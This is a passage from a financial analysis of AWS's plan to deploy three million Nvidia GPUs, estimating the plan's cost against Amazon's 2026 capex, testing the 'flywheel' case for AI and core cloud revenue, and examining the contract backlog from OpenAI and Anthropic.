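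Operators get around this limit by serving many users at once, so that one reading of the parameters produces a token for each of them. Each reading then requires more arithmetic, and each user waits longer. This trade-off probably explains much of Buck's tenfold claim, which applies to "high interactivity", meaning fast answers for each user. To give fast answers, an operator can serve only a few users at a time, and an older system may be close to its top speed. Even a modest improvement in hardware can then multiply the output. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) describes a benchmark in which Blackwell racks performed up to 100 times better than H100s, although a Blackwell GPU is only about 2.5 times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic.

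Software can matter even more than the chip. In the same benchmark, at 150 tokens per second for each user, the cost of running a model on GB300 fell 21-fold, from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens, when the model proposed and checked several tokens at once. The tenfold claim for the new GPU is hard to judge because Buck did not say whether both machines ran the same, equally well-tuned software.

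Epoch AI warns that H100-equivalents are approximate and work best for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit. For inference, one alternative is to convert by memory bandwidth. A Blackwell Ultra has 2.4 times the bandwidth of an H100, a Rubin 5.7 times and a Rubin Ultra 9.6 times. AWS's three million GPUs would then equal about 13 million H100s with the early-weighted mix and 20 million with the late-weighted one, around a third less than when converted by arithmetic speed.

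But bandwidth leaves out the fast wiring between GPUs in a rack, which is a large part of what AWS is paying for. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* introduced an index that accounts for both memory and communication between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents may well understate what the newer GPUs add for customers who mainly run agents.

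## Estimating the cost and placing it in Amazon's $220 billion

Based on analysts' estimates for complete systems, AWS's three million GPUs would cost roughly $260 billion to $340 billion, not including buildings. That is more than the $220 billion Amazon expects to spend on everything in 2026. But most of the GPUs will arrive after 2026, so the plan probably accounts for only a tenth to a fifth of its budget for that year.

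### What the $220 billion covers

The $220 billion is cash capex, which is what Amazon pays during the year to buy property and equipment. It largely excludes leased equipment. The total for 2025 was $128 billion, according to D'Innocenzio. When Amazon made its original $200 billion forecast for 2026, it named AI, chips, robotics and satellites as the opportunities behind the spending.

Most of the money goes to AWS, but Amazon doesn't publish a breakdown. AWS spends its share on Trainium chips, ordinary servers, storage and networking as well as Nvidia GPUs. Outside AWS, Amazon planned to more than double its fleet of robotic arms in 2026, according to VectorShift's transcript of the July earnings call.

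The 2026 budget also includes buildings that will open in 2028, because, as Jassy explained on that call, AWS starts spending on a data center about two years before it can put servers inside. Amazon won't pay for most of the GPUs in those buildings until much closer to their opening.

Memory prices caused the July increase, so the extra $20 billion pays for more expensive parts rather than more capacity. AWS can't easily recover it from existing customers because, according to Jassy, contracts keep their agreed prices for the full term and only new ones reflect higher costs.

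Amazon's quarterly spending provides a rough check on the forecast. Amazon spent $43.2 billion in the first quarter, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, and $53.1 billion in the second. It spent $75.9 billion in the third, according to *盘后股价下跌超7%，亚马逊高额资本支出“吓坏”华尔街* (陆, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

220 − (43.2 + 53.1 + 75.9) = $47.8 billion left for the fourth quarter

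Amazon's spending would have to fall by more than a third from the third quarter to the fourth to end the year at $220 billion. If it stayed at the third-quarter level, the total would be $248 billion. Third-quarter spending may have been high because Amazon paid for a large batch of equipment, but it wouldn't be surprising if the year's total exceeded $220 billion.

Jassy expects Amazon to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, according to *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). Amazon has planned its capital spending eight to ten quarters ahead, to late 2028 or early 2029, so it presumably has its own figures for almost the whole GPU plan.

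### What one GPU costs

A price "per GPU" can mean the GPU alone or its share of a complete system, which can be nearly twice as much. In May 2026, Morgan Stanley estimated that a large cloud company would pay about $7.8 million for a Rubin NVL72 system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. At $55,000 each, the 72 GPUs come to $3.96 million, about half of the total. Memory adds around $2 million and the 36 CPUs $180,000. That leaves about $1.7 million for switches, circuit boards, power supplies, cooling and assembly.

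The same bank put a Blackwell Ultra rack at about $4 million. The GPUs account for roughly $2.5 million of that, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*.

Nvidia has yet to release Rubin Ultra, but Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra rack costs could reach $21 million* gives an estimated price for a rack of 144 GPUs. It doesn't price the GPUs separately, so the table's figure is based on the assumption that they make up the same share of the price as in a Rubin rack.

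| Generation | Price of system | GPUs in system | Price per GPU, whole system | Price per GPU, GPU alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra | $4.0 million | 72 | $55,600 | $34,700 |
| Rubin | $7.8 million | 72 | $108,300 | $55,000 |
| Rubin Ultra | $21 million | 144 | $145,800 | about $74,000 |

The whole-system price is the better one for judging the plan, since AWS can't use a GPU without the rest of the machine.

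Estimates of the Rubin price have mostly risen, though they may not all count the same parts. *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), a Goldman Sachs study that uses projections from early March, puts the cost of a Rubin GPU and its share of the server at $80,500, or $5.8 million for 72. A source told Tom's Hardware in late March that a rack would cost around $7 million. After Morgan Stanley published its $7.8 million estimate, the research firm Bernstein called that figure out of date and suggested $9.1 million.

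### Multiplying out the prices

The table below applies these prices to the two mixes from the comparison of computing power. The early-weighted mix is half Blackwell Ultras, and the late-weighted mix is mostly Rubins and Rubin Ultras.

| | Early-weighted | Late-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra | $83 billion | $22 billion |
| Rubin | $130 billion | $173 billion |
| Rubin Ultra | $44 billion | $146 billion |
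| Total, whole systems | $257 billion | $341 billion |
| Total, GPUs alone | $140 billion | $176 billion |

A quoted price for "three million GPUs" could reasonably be $150 billion or $300 billion, depending on whether it includes the rest of the system.

The late-weighted mix costs a third more than the early-weighted one but supplies two-thirds more computing power. At these prices, AWS pays about $22,000 for the computing power of one H100 when it buys Blackwell Ultra GPUs, $12,300 when it buys Rubin and $8,200 when it buys Rubin Ultra. AWS therefore has a good reason to buy the newer GPUs as soon as Nvidia can supply them, even though each one costs much more.

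### Checking against the cost of a gigawatt

Companies also quote the cost of AI data centers per gigawatt of power capacity. On Nvidia's August earnings call, Kress estimated that Nvidia could earn revenue of about $25 billion per gigawatt from Blackwell and $40 billion from Vera Rubin, including CPUs and networking. According to StatementDog's transcript of the call, *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, Kress also described a site where 4.25 gigawatts would support about 1.5 million GPUs.

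1,500,000 ÷ 4.25 ≈ 353,000 GPUs per gigawatt

Dividing the revenue by that number gives about $71,000 per Blackwell GPU and $113,000 per Rubin. The Rubin figure is within 5% of the estimate from rack prices. The Blackwell figure is probably too high, because Blackwells draw less power than Rubins, so more of them should fit in a gigawatt.

If Rubin Ultra brings Nvidia the same $40 billion per gigawatt as Rubin, the plan costs $276 billion with the early-weighted mix and $323 billion with the late-weighted one. Both totals fall within the range estimated from rack prices. This agreement gives the estimate some support, but the two methods aren't fully independent because both depend on what Nvidia charges. Kress's figures also assume that the customer buys nearly everything from Nvidia, while AWS uses a lot of its own network equipment.

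Neither method includes the buildings. Foxconn, a Taiwanese manufacturer that assembles Nvidia's racks, estimates that a complete Vera Rubin data center would cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt. According to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, a one-gigawatt site would hold up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each.

3,557 × $9.1 million ≈ $32.4 billion for racks
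$47 billion − $32.4 billion = $14.6 billion for everything else

Racks therefore make up 69% of the cost. The remaining 31% is close to the share in a separate Bernstein breakdown, reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, where nearly a third of spending goes to mechanical and electrical systems such as generators, transformers and cooling. Lee and Greenbaum put the next generation of AI data centers at $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt without the computers, which is similar to or somewhat higher than the non-rack cost here.

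By Nvidia's ratio, three million GPUs need about 8.5 gigawatts. At $14.6 billion to $20 billion each, the buildings and their equipment would add $124 billion to $170 billion, for a total of roughly $380 billion to $510 billion. (Foxconn's design fits only about 256,000 GPUs in a gigawatt, which would push the building costs higher.)

Counting all of that toward the GPU plan would slightly overstate the plan's cost. AWS leases some of its buildings, had already paid for part of the construction before announcing the plan, and expects each data center to house at least five generations of servers.

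Some published costs per gigawatt are annual, so they look far lower than upfront costs. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt Blackwell data center costs $8.5 billion a year, which includes running costs such as electricity and staff, plus the purchase price spread over the equipment's life. Multiplying that by 8.5 gigawatts would give the yearly cost of owning and running the capacity, not the price of building it.

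### Which assumptions matter most

The assumed mix of GPU generations moves the estimate by $84 billion, more than any other single assumption. This table shows how the two totals for whole systems change when one of the other assumptions changes.

| Change | Early-weighted | Late-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin racks cost $9.1 million | +$22 billion | +$29 billion |
| Rubin Ultra racks cost $27.3 million | +$13 billion | +$44 billion |
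| AWS buys the CPUs' memory itself | −$18 billion | −$24 billion |
| Nvidia gives a further 10% discount | −$26 billion | −$34 billion |
| AWS adds switches to link the racks | +$12 billion | +$12 billion |

Memory prices are behind the first change. Bernstein expects the fast memory inside a Rubin GPU to cost $53 a gigabyte in 2027, according to Zafar in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. Bernstein had to assume only about $16.60 a gigabyte to arrive at Morgan Stanley's rack price. It also expects Nvidia to pass the increase on to customers.

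The higher Rubin Ultra price corrects for a likely underestimate by Digital Citizen, which lists an ordinary Rubin rack at $6 million, compared with Morgan Stanley's $7.8 million. Raising Digital Citizen's Rubin Ultra price in the same proportion gives $27.3 million. Digital Citizen's estimate also assumes 576 gigabytes of memory per GPU, a little over half the amount in more recent roadmaps.

AWS could offset some of this by buying the memory for the CPUs directly. Morgan Stanley assumed that Nvidia resells those modules at a 70% gross margin, so memory that costs Nvidia $30 sells for $100. Without the markup, a rack would cost about $6.7 million, according to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Rack Priced at $7.8 Million, Double That of Blackwell* (2026). The saving in the table is correct only if the $6.7 million still includes the memory at cost.

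A further discount is harder to predict. Morgan Stanley's prices are already for cloud companies that buy in volume, and Nvidia has little reason to go lower while it can't meet demand. But AWS is a very large customer with its own competing chip, and Nvidia could afford to lower its price because it expected to keep a gross margin of over 70%. SiliconANGLE argues that in a shortage, a buyer should value a firm contract more than a discount of a few percentage points.

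Networking costs little by comparison. Bernstein estimates that switches make up around 3% of a data center's cost, or about $1.4 billion of Foxconn's $47 billion per gigawatt. The rack price already includes some switches, so $12 billion is probably an upper limit for the remaining ones.

Lee and Greenbaum, by contrast, find that memory has only a modest effect on the total cost of the AI build-out through 2031, and they expect prices to return to normal as suppliers expand. They may be right about the longer period. But AWS plans to install all of these GPUs by the end of 2028, and memory prices had already added 10% to Amazon's spending forecast in half a year.

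### Comparing the cost with Amazon's capex

The table below spreads the whole-system cost over three years, using Amazon's dates for the second batch. In both mixes, AWS installs all the Blackwell Ultras first, then the Rubins and finally the Rubin Ultras.

| Year | GPUs added | Cost, early-weighted | Cost, late-weighted | Amazon's total capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.4 million | $22 billion | $22 billion | about $220 billion |
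| 2027 | 1.6 million | $115 billion | $173 billion | "meaningfully more" |
| 2028 | 1.0 million | $120 billion | $146 billion | no forecast |

On Amazon's dates, the plan takes up a tenth of the company's 2026 capex. On Nvidia's dates, AWS gets about 0.85 million GPUs that year at a cost of $47 billion, or 21% of capex. The share is almost as high on Amazon's dates if AWS pays for its machines three months before it uses them, because the 2026 bill then includes the GPUs it installs in early 2027. Longer payment terms from Nvidia would move some of that cost back into 2027.

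The plan becomes much more expensive in 2027. If $22 billion to $47 billion of the 2026 budget goes to the plan, everything else comes to $173 billion to $198 billion. Keeping that other spending level and adding the 2027 GPUs would take Amazon's capex to between $288 billion and $371 billion, an increase of 31% to 69%. (The true figure could be a little lower, since some of the other spending in 2026 went on Nvidia GPUs that AWS had ordered before March.)

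An increase of that size would be broadly in line with the rest of the industry. Kress expected capex at the five largest cloud companies to rise from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027. At the same growth rate, Amazon's spending would reach about $358 billion, enough to cover either mix at the lower estimate of other spending.

Amazon gave its first forecast for 2026 in early February of that year, so its first forecast for 2027 will probably come in February 2027. A forecast well below $290 billion would be hard to reconcile with 1.6 million new GPUs at these prices. AWS would have to be paying less than analysts think, leasing some of the machines, cutting spending elsewhere or installing more of the GPUs in 2028.

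## Testing the business case: Matt Wood's flywheel

Matt Wood, AWS's chief AI and technology officer, argues that AI capacity earns AWS more than the fees customers pay to use it. He says customers who use AI also buy more of AWS's other services, which in turn lead them to use more AI. Amazon calls this loop a flywheel. AWS's reported revenue fits the argument, but it would look much the same if businesses were moving to the cloud for reasons unrelated to AI, or if a few large AI companies accounted for most of the growth. Even if Wood is right, the flywheel can only amplify demand that comes from another source.

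### Wood's argument in four steps

Wood made the case to Haranas (2026), in *AWS’ $220B AI Plan Is Driving A Sales Flywheel Effect*, and insisted that Amazon was not investing "on a whim". His argument breaks down into four claims:

1. Customers who use more AI run more agents.
2. Agents use more CPUs, storage and other "core" services, which is Amazon's word for everything AWS sells that isn't AI.
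3. That activity leaves customers with more data and more applications on AWS.
4. More data and applications give customers more uses for AI.

There is good evidence that agents are multiplying. Millward reported that AgentCore, an AWS service for running agents, has tens of thousands of customers, and that they deployed twice as many agents in the third quarter of 2026 as in the previous three quarters combined.

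Agents use core services as well as AI accelerators. An agent fixing a bug needs an accelerator to run the model that decides what to change, but it tests the repaired program on an ordinary CPU. Wood recommended Graviton, Amazon's own line of CPUs, for this work. AI developers also need CPUs for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts many tasks and its successes and failures determine how its parameters change. If the tasks involve programming, a CPU has to run every attempt. In April, according to MarketBeat's transcript, Jassy said Meta had committed to using tens of millions of Graviton cores for the CPU-heavy work of AI agents.

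The last two claims are weaker. Agents do produce data, but a retailer that stores ten times as many server logs doesn't need ten times as many answers from an AI model. New applications are a more convincing source of further AI demand, because an application with a built-in model sends it requests whenever people use the application.

### Jassy's version starts with the move to the cloud

On the October earnings call, Jassy described a similar loop with a different starting point. AWS's features, security and reliability persuade customers to move their applications and data there. Those customers then want to run AI close to their data, which uses more core computing, storage and networking. AWS reinvests in its services, which attracts more customers. The Chinese financial news article *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) adds that Jassy borrowed the flywheel idea from Jim Collins's business book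 *Good to Great* and said the returns would not depend on a shortage of computing power.

In Wood's version, AI use starts the loop, so late delivery of GPUs would also hold back core sales. In Jassy's version, the ordinary cloud business starts it, so AWS could keep signing up new core customers while it waited for GPUs.

Jassy's version also relies on customers wanting AI near their data. Amazon's stated reason is speed. Distance matters little for a single question, because a model usually takes far longer to generate an answer than the data takes to travel. It matters more for agents, which may query a database many times. If each trip to a distant database takes 0.06 seconds and an agent makes 200 queries one after another, distance adds 12 seconds. Companies may also prefer to keep sensitive data with one provider.

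Jassy was already making this argument in July 2025, when investors were worried about AWS's growth. Fortune (2025) reported that he avoided a direct answer when an analyst asked whether growth would speed up later that year. It rose to 20% in the third quarter of 2025 and 39.3% a year later.

AWS's rivals have grown faster, although Jassy says AWS holds far more applications and data than anyone else. Constellation Research's *AWS Q3 revenue growth accelerates to 20%, best growth since 2022* put growth at 40% for Microsoft's Azure and 34% for Google Cloud in the same quarter of 2025. By October 2026, CRN was reporting 103% growth at Google Cloud, in a headline linked from Millward's article. This suggests that many customers are willing to use AI outside AWS, but it doesn't refute Jassy, because smaller businesses find it easier to grow by a large percentage.

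### A small model of the loop

Suppose each dollar that customers spend on AI brings c dollars of core spending, and each dollar of core spending brings d dollars of AI spending. If c is 0.5 and d is 0.2, one new dollar of AI spending brings 50 cents of core spending. Those 50 cents bring 10 cents of AI spending, which brings another 5 cents of core, and so on. Each trip around the loop is cd times the size of the one before, in this case a tenth. Adding up all the trips gives:

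AI: 1 + 0.10 + 0.01 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − cd) ≈ $1.11
Core: 0.50 + 0.05 + 0.005 + … = c ÷ (1 − cd) ≈ $0.56
Total: (1 + c) ÷ (1 − cd) = 1.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ $1.67

These values of c and d are only illustrations. The table shows how much the total depends on them.

| c | d | cd | Total from one initial AI dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | $1.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | $1.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | $2.14 |
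| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | $4.00 |

With c at 0.5 and no feedback (d = 0), the total would still be $1.50, so the feedback adds only 17 cents. Unless d is quite large, the flywheel is mostly AI customers buying other AWS services. Those purchases are worth a good deal to AWS, but they are a more ordinary benefit than a self-reinforcing loop.

The model can also start with a dollar of core spending, as Jassy's version does. The total is then (1 + d) ÷ (1 − cd), or about $1.33 with the same values.

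As long as cd is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the effect dies out. The loop multiplies outside demand, so if that demand stops growing, AWS's revenue soon stops growing too. If cd were 1 or more, the rounds would never shrink, and spending would keep growing until AWS ran out of machines or its customers ran out of money. With c at 0.5, that would require every core dollar to bring at least two dollars of AI spending. AWS was far from that ratio in the second quarter of 2026, when it earned nearly six dollars from core services for every dollar from AI.

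The flywheel also raises the rate of growth only while c or d is rising. If both stay the same and outside demand grows by 20% a year, total revenue grows by 20% a year, from a higher level. Brian Olsavsky, Amazon's chief financial officer, expects the link between AI and core spending to strengthen as customers put more of their AI projects into everyday use. If c rose from 0.5 to 0.8, each dollar of outside demand for AI would bring in $2.14 of revenue instead of $1.67, a one-time gain of 29%.

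The shortage of computing power weakens the loop for now. If AWS has no spare accelerators, the extra AI demand from the second round has to wait and brings in no revenue. The total then stays at $1.50, assuming AWS still has enough CPUs and storage.

These figures are all revenue, not profit. To earn the extra 56 cents, AWS has to spend money on CPUs, storage and buildings for the core services.

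### What AWS's revenue shows

AWS's growth rose in each of the first three quarters of 2026, as Amazon (2026) and its later results show.

| Quarter of 2026 | AWS revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Increase on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $37.6 billion | 28% | $2.0 billion |
| Second | $42.2 billion | 37% | $4.6 billion |
| Third | $46.0 billion | 39.3% | $3.8 billion |

The second quarter gives the best test, because Amazon also disclosed its AI revenue. AWS took in $30.9 billion in the same quarter of 2025, according to Fortune. Multiplying the difference by four gives the annualized increase:

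(42.2 − 30.9) × 4 ≈ $45 billion

AWS's AI revenue was running at more than $25 billion a year and growing at a "triple-digit" percentage rate, according to Amazon (2026), so it had at least doubled in a year. If the current figure was exactly $25 billion, AI revenue had grown by between $12.5 billion and $25 billion. That leaves $20 billion to $33 billion of AWS's growth that Amazon did not label as AI. In an answer on the July call, Jassy described AI revenue as "well over" $25 billion. If it was $28 billion, the $20 billion would fall to about $17 billion.

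(Amazon also reported more than $25 billion a year from its chips business. Adding that to the AI figure would probably count some revenue twice, since a customer who rents a Trainium chip is buying both AI and an Amazon chip.)

Core revenue therefore grew by roughly 16% to 29% in a year, which is fast for a business of its size. In October, Jassy said revenue from core computing and storage was growing at its fastest rate in years, according to 鲍. A working flywheel would make AI and core revenue rise together like this.

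The same numbers set an upper limit on c. If AI had caused all of the core growth, each new AI dollar would have brought between $0.80 (20 ÷ 25) and about $2.60 (33 ÷ 12.5) of core spending. If c were a more modest 0.5, AI would account for between a fifth and three-fifths of the core growth.

The loop's effect is easy to overstate. Suppose AI revenue grew by $25 billion and core revenue by $20 billion. Crediting AI with all of the core growth makes c equal to 0.8, and crediting core with all of the AI growth makes d equal to 1.25. Their product is 1, which would mean that the loop had produced all $45 billion with no new demand from outside. That can't be right, because AI developers have brought AWS a great deal of work unrelated to data they already kept there.

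AI has recently become the larger source of growth. AWS's AI revenue was running at more than $15 billion a year in the first quarter, so it rose by about $10 billion in three months, out of AWS's total increase of $18 billion. Amazon gave both AI figures only as "more than" a round number, so the true increase in AI revenue could easily be a few billion dollars higher or lower.

Customers' use of Amazon Bedrock, the service that gives companies access to finished models, has grown even faster:

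- In the first quarter, customers spent 170% more on Bedrock than in the quarter before.
- In the second, they spent more than in all previous quarters combined.
- In the third, Bedrock processed nearly 17 times as many tokens as a year earlier, and Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much.

The Fortune 500 figure is the most useful for Wood's case because it shows that demand for AI extends beyond companies that develop AI models. But Amazon gave only a multiple, not the amount spent, and sevenfold growth is much easier from a small base. Token counts are a poor guide to revenue because prices per token differ widely and tend to fall. The Bedrock figures also don't show whether the same customers bought more core services.

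Bedrock is even weaker evidence for buying Nvidia GPUs, because it runs most of its inference on Amazon's own Trainium chips, and the flywheel works just as well with those.

### What else could explain the growth

Ordinary migration to the cloud could account for much of the core growth. Jassy estimates that 85% of the world's IT spending still goes on computers that companies run themselves, and he says companies are now moving even systems that many people expected never to leave, such as mainframes. The memory shortage has given them another reason to move. On the April call, he said memory makers were serving their largest customers first, so cloud companies could get supplies that smaller buyers couldn't. A company that moved its accounting system to AWS for that reason would increase core revenue without using any AI.

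Amazon says AI is one of the reasons customers move to the cloud. On the July call, Olsavsky said that customers who want the full benefit of AI are speeding up their move, according to VectorShift. That is plausible, but it makes the flywheel harder to test, because AWS can then count almost any migration as an effect of AI. A test would have to establish whether the customer would have moved anyway, and when.

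Olsavsky's other evidence is a "strong correlation" between customers' spending on AI and the growth in their core spending. The flywheel would produce such a correlation, but so would rapid growth among some customers, since a start-up that doubles its number of users needs more of everything. Futurum Group's *Amazon Q2 2026* (2026) supports Amazon's claim that customers are buying more core services around their AI work. This is an outside opinion, but it is based on a review of Amazon's results, so it adds little new evidence.

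A few large customers could produce the same figures. AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI need huge numbers of accelerators, as well as CPUs for reinforcement learning. Their AI work does lead them to use core services, and c might even be high for them. But they came to AWS to build and run models, and the records of their training runs don't increase other companies' demand for AI. Their spending is mostly demand from outside the loop, and AWS could lose a lot of it if a single developer ran short of money or moved its work elsewhere.

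Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley raised this concern on the April call when he asked how much of AWS's backlog came from customers other than the big AI developers. Jassy replied that there was "reasonable breadth" and that the backlog wasn't just from one or two customers, but he gave no percentage.

Jassy gave a more revealing answer in July, when Nowak asked how long AWS would need to keep building data centers. He said demand for AI was shaped like a barbell, with AI developers and a few hugely popular applications at one end and companies using AI to save money, for example by automating customer service, at the other. In the middle were companies' existing everyday systems, most of which make little use of AI so far. He expected the middle to become the largest part of the market, but admitted he didn't know whether it would grow as steeply as demand from the AI developers had.

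The flywheel has to work for the companies in that middle. A bank or an airline with years of records and hundreds of applications on AWS has the kind of data that could lead to more AI use. If most of these companies have barely started, we can't learn much from the growth in the first three quarters of 2026 about how strongly the flywheel will work for them. This partly helps Amazon's case, because the largest source of demand may still be to come, but it also means that AWS is ordering GPUs before anyone can measure the effect Wood describes.

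New capacity is another possible cause. In July, Justin Post of Bank of America asked whether AWS's growth had sped up because a lot of capacity had come online that quarter. Jassy first listed other causes, including AWS's range of services, its reliability, migration and the demand AI creates for core services, then agreed that AWS was adding a lot of capacity. Both explanations could be true, but when customers are waiting for machines, revenue depends mainly on how quickly AWS installs them. Revenue rose by less in the third quarter than in the second, which could mean that AWS installed less capacity.

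Higher prices may also have contributed. New contracts reflect the rising cost of memory, and AWS was reportedly charging more for short-term use of an older generation of Trainium in the third quarter than in the first half of the year. Revenue growth that comes from higher prices doesn't show that customers are using more.

Investors object mainly to the plan's cost. D'Innocenzio reported that Amazon's shares fell 7% after the October results, partly because the company was spending more cash than it took in, even though AWS had its fastest growth in nearly five years. Even if customers use far more AI and core services, as Wood predicts, AWS could still have paid too much for the machines.

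### What the 40% forecast requires

Jassy expects AWS's revenue to grow by more than 40% in 2027 and again in 2028. AWS earned $125.8 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. If it earns about $50 billion in the fourth, the total for the year will be roughly $176 billion, and growth of 40% would then mean:

2027: $176 billion × 1.4 ≈ $246 billion, an increase of $70 billion
2028: $246 billion × 1.4 ≈ $345 billion, an increase of $98 billion

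The increase in 2027 would be about a third larger than the $52 billion that AWS added to its annualized revenue in the year to September 2026.

With c at 0.5 and d at 0.2, the model suggests that each dollar of outside demand would produce $1.67 of new revenue if it starts with AI, and $1.33 if it starts with core services. AWS would therefore need $42 billion to $53 billion of new outside demand in 2027, and the flywheel would supply the other $17 billion to $28 billion. In 2028, AWS would need another $59 billion to $74 billion of outside demand.

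The forecast doesn't rely on the flywheel alone, since customers had already reserved most of AWS's 2027 capacity by July. The forecast for 2028 is less certain because customers had reserved only part of that year's capacity, and more of the demand may have to come from the companies in the middle of Jassy's barbell.

Jassy also believes that AWS can reach $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. Starting from $184 billion, AWS would have to keep growing by about 40% a year to get there in five years, or about 18% a year to get there in ten. The lower rate is below AWS's growth rate in late 2025, when Jassy was still describing a recovery.

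### Disclosures that would settle the matter

AWS bills customers separately for each service, so it could measure the effect itself. The most useful disclosure would compare core spending by customers who started using AI with that of similar customers who didn't.

Suppose a group of customers spends $100 million a year on core services before adopting AI. A year later, it spends $135 million on core services and $30 million on AI. Similar customers who didn't adopt AI increased their core spending by 20%, so the first group would probably have reached $120 million without AI. AI brought the remaining $15 million, so c is 15 ÷ 30, or 0.5.

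The two groups would have to be alike in size, industry and earlier growth. Otherwise the comparison might only show that fast-growing companies adopt AI sooner. AWS's shortage of capacity offers a way around this problem, because some customers who wanted accelerators presumably got them months later than others, for reasons unrelated to their own plans. If core spending rose soon after both the early and late customers got their accelerators, and not before, AI would be the likely cause.

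Measuring d would take the opposite comparison. AWS could look at companies that moved to its cloud for reasons unrelated to AI, such as an expiring data center lease, and report how much they spent on AI over the next two years compared with similar companies that hadn't yet moved.

Amazon may not want to publish anything so detailed, but simpler figures would help:

- **AI revenue for every quarter**, as an exact figure with a definition of what it includes, would let readers calculate core growth without the wide range above.
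- **Growth in AI and core revenue without the ten largest customers** would show whether the pattern holds for ordinary companies.
- **Separate figures for price and usage** would show how much of the growth came from customers doing more.

Wood's argument would be much stronger if core revenue, excluding the largest customers, kept growing by more than 20% a year and most of that growth came from companies that had recently adopted AI. If the growth disappeared when those customers were excluded, the case for more GPUs would depend on how much they had agreed to buy and whether they could pay.

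## Who has already ordered the capacity

By the end of September 2026, customers had signed contracts for $578 billion of AWS services that AWS had yet to deliver. About two-fifths of that comes from the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of what they have ordered runs on Amazon's Trainium chips. Only one of their three large AWS contracts is for Nvidia GPUs, and it is worth $38 billion.

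### What the backlog measures

AWS's backlog rises when a customer signs a contract and falls as AWS delivers the service. Amazon includes only contracts with an original term of more than a year, so on-demand rentals never appear in it.

| End of | AWS backlog |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | $200 billion |
| March 2026 | $364 billion |
| June 2026 | $496 billion |
| September 2026 | $578 billion |

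The backlog nearly tripled in a year. Jassy gave the first figure on the call covered by MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) and, according to 鲍, the last on the October 2026 call. The March figure comes from Amazon's quarterly report, which the investor Tunguz cites, and the June figure comes from Millward's *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (2026).

The change over a quarter understates how much customers sign, because AWS is delivering on older contracts at the same time:

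new contracts = rise in backlog + revenue delivered under existing contracts

In the third quarter of 2026, AWS's backlog rose by $82 billion. An unknown part of its $46 billion in revenue that quarter came from contracts in the backlog, so customers signed between $82 billion and $128 billion of new contracts.

In March, the contracts in the backlog had an average of 5.5 years left to run. If that still held in September, the $578 billion would bring in about $105 billion a year, or 57% of AWS's current annual revenue. The average has probably lengthened since March, because Anthropic signed a ten-year contract in April. At seven years, annual revenue from the backlog would be $83 billion. The revenue won't be spread evenly over those years, because Amazon records it as customers use the service, and they can't use machines that AWS hasn't installed yet.

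Jassy's forecast that a shortage will probably last through 2027 is about demand, which includes customers who haven't signed anything. He also called the demand for 2028 "striking", but it isn't clear how much of that year customers have booked. According to the Chinese summary in StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), they have reserved most of the capacity for both 2027 and 2028. The safer claim is the narrower one in Bishop's *Amazon earnings preview* (2026), which reports only that they had booked 2026 and most of 2027.

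Demand without signed contracts is weaker evidence than backlog. A customer who needs 10,000 GPUs may ask three cloud companies for them and sign with one, so the same need can appear in three companies' forecasts. Some customers would also drop out if AWS charged more.

### The largest known contracts

OpenAI's first large contract with AWS, announced in November 2025, committed it to spending $38 billion over seven years, mainly on hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs, including Blackwell Ultras. In February 2026, the companies expanded the contract by $100 billion over eight years, and OpenAI agreed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Neither announcement gave a minimum payment or cancellation terms. Amazon also listed OpenAI among the customers that signed new AWS agreements around the third quarter of 2026, but didn't give the size of OpenAI's agreement.

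Anthropic's contract is much better documented, because the company had to describe it in its filing to go public. In April 2026, Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion on AWS technologies over ten years, for up to five gigawatts of capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the terms from the November 2 version of the filing. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, and it pays the difference if it spends less. It can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach.

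| Contract | Value | Length | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2025 | $38 billion | 7 years | Nvidia GPUs |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | $100 billion | 8 years | Trainium |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | at least $110 billion | 10 years | Trainium and Graviton |

Anthropic's commitment covers the second to fourth generations of Trainium and, according to Amazon, tens of millions of Graviton CPU cores. Neither company mentions Nvidia GPUs in its description of the agreement. The $210 billion in the last two rows therefore doesn't support the GPU plan, and it competes with the plan for power. The two developers' Trainium capacity could need up to seven gigawatts, while the three million GPUs need about 8.5.

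OpenAI's $38 billion contract covers only the early part of the plan. AWS aimed to have all of OpenAI's GPUs running by the end of 2026, although OpenAI can expand the order later. Some of those GPUs were probably in place before AWS announced the plan in March, and any installed since then could count toward the first million. Almost none of the GPUs due in 2027 and 2028 have a publicly named customer.

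The contract does give a rough idea of what a large customer pays. If it covers 200,000 GPUs for the full seven years, the price works out as follows:

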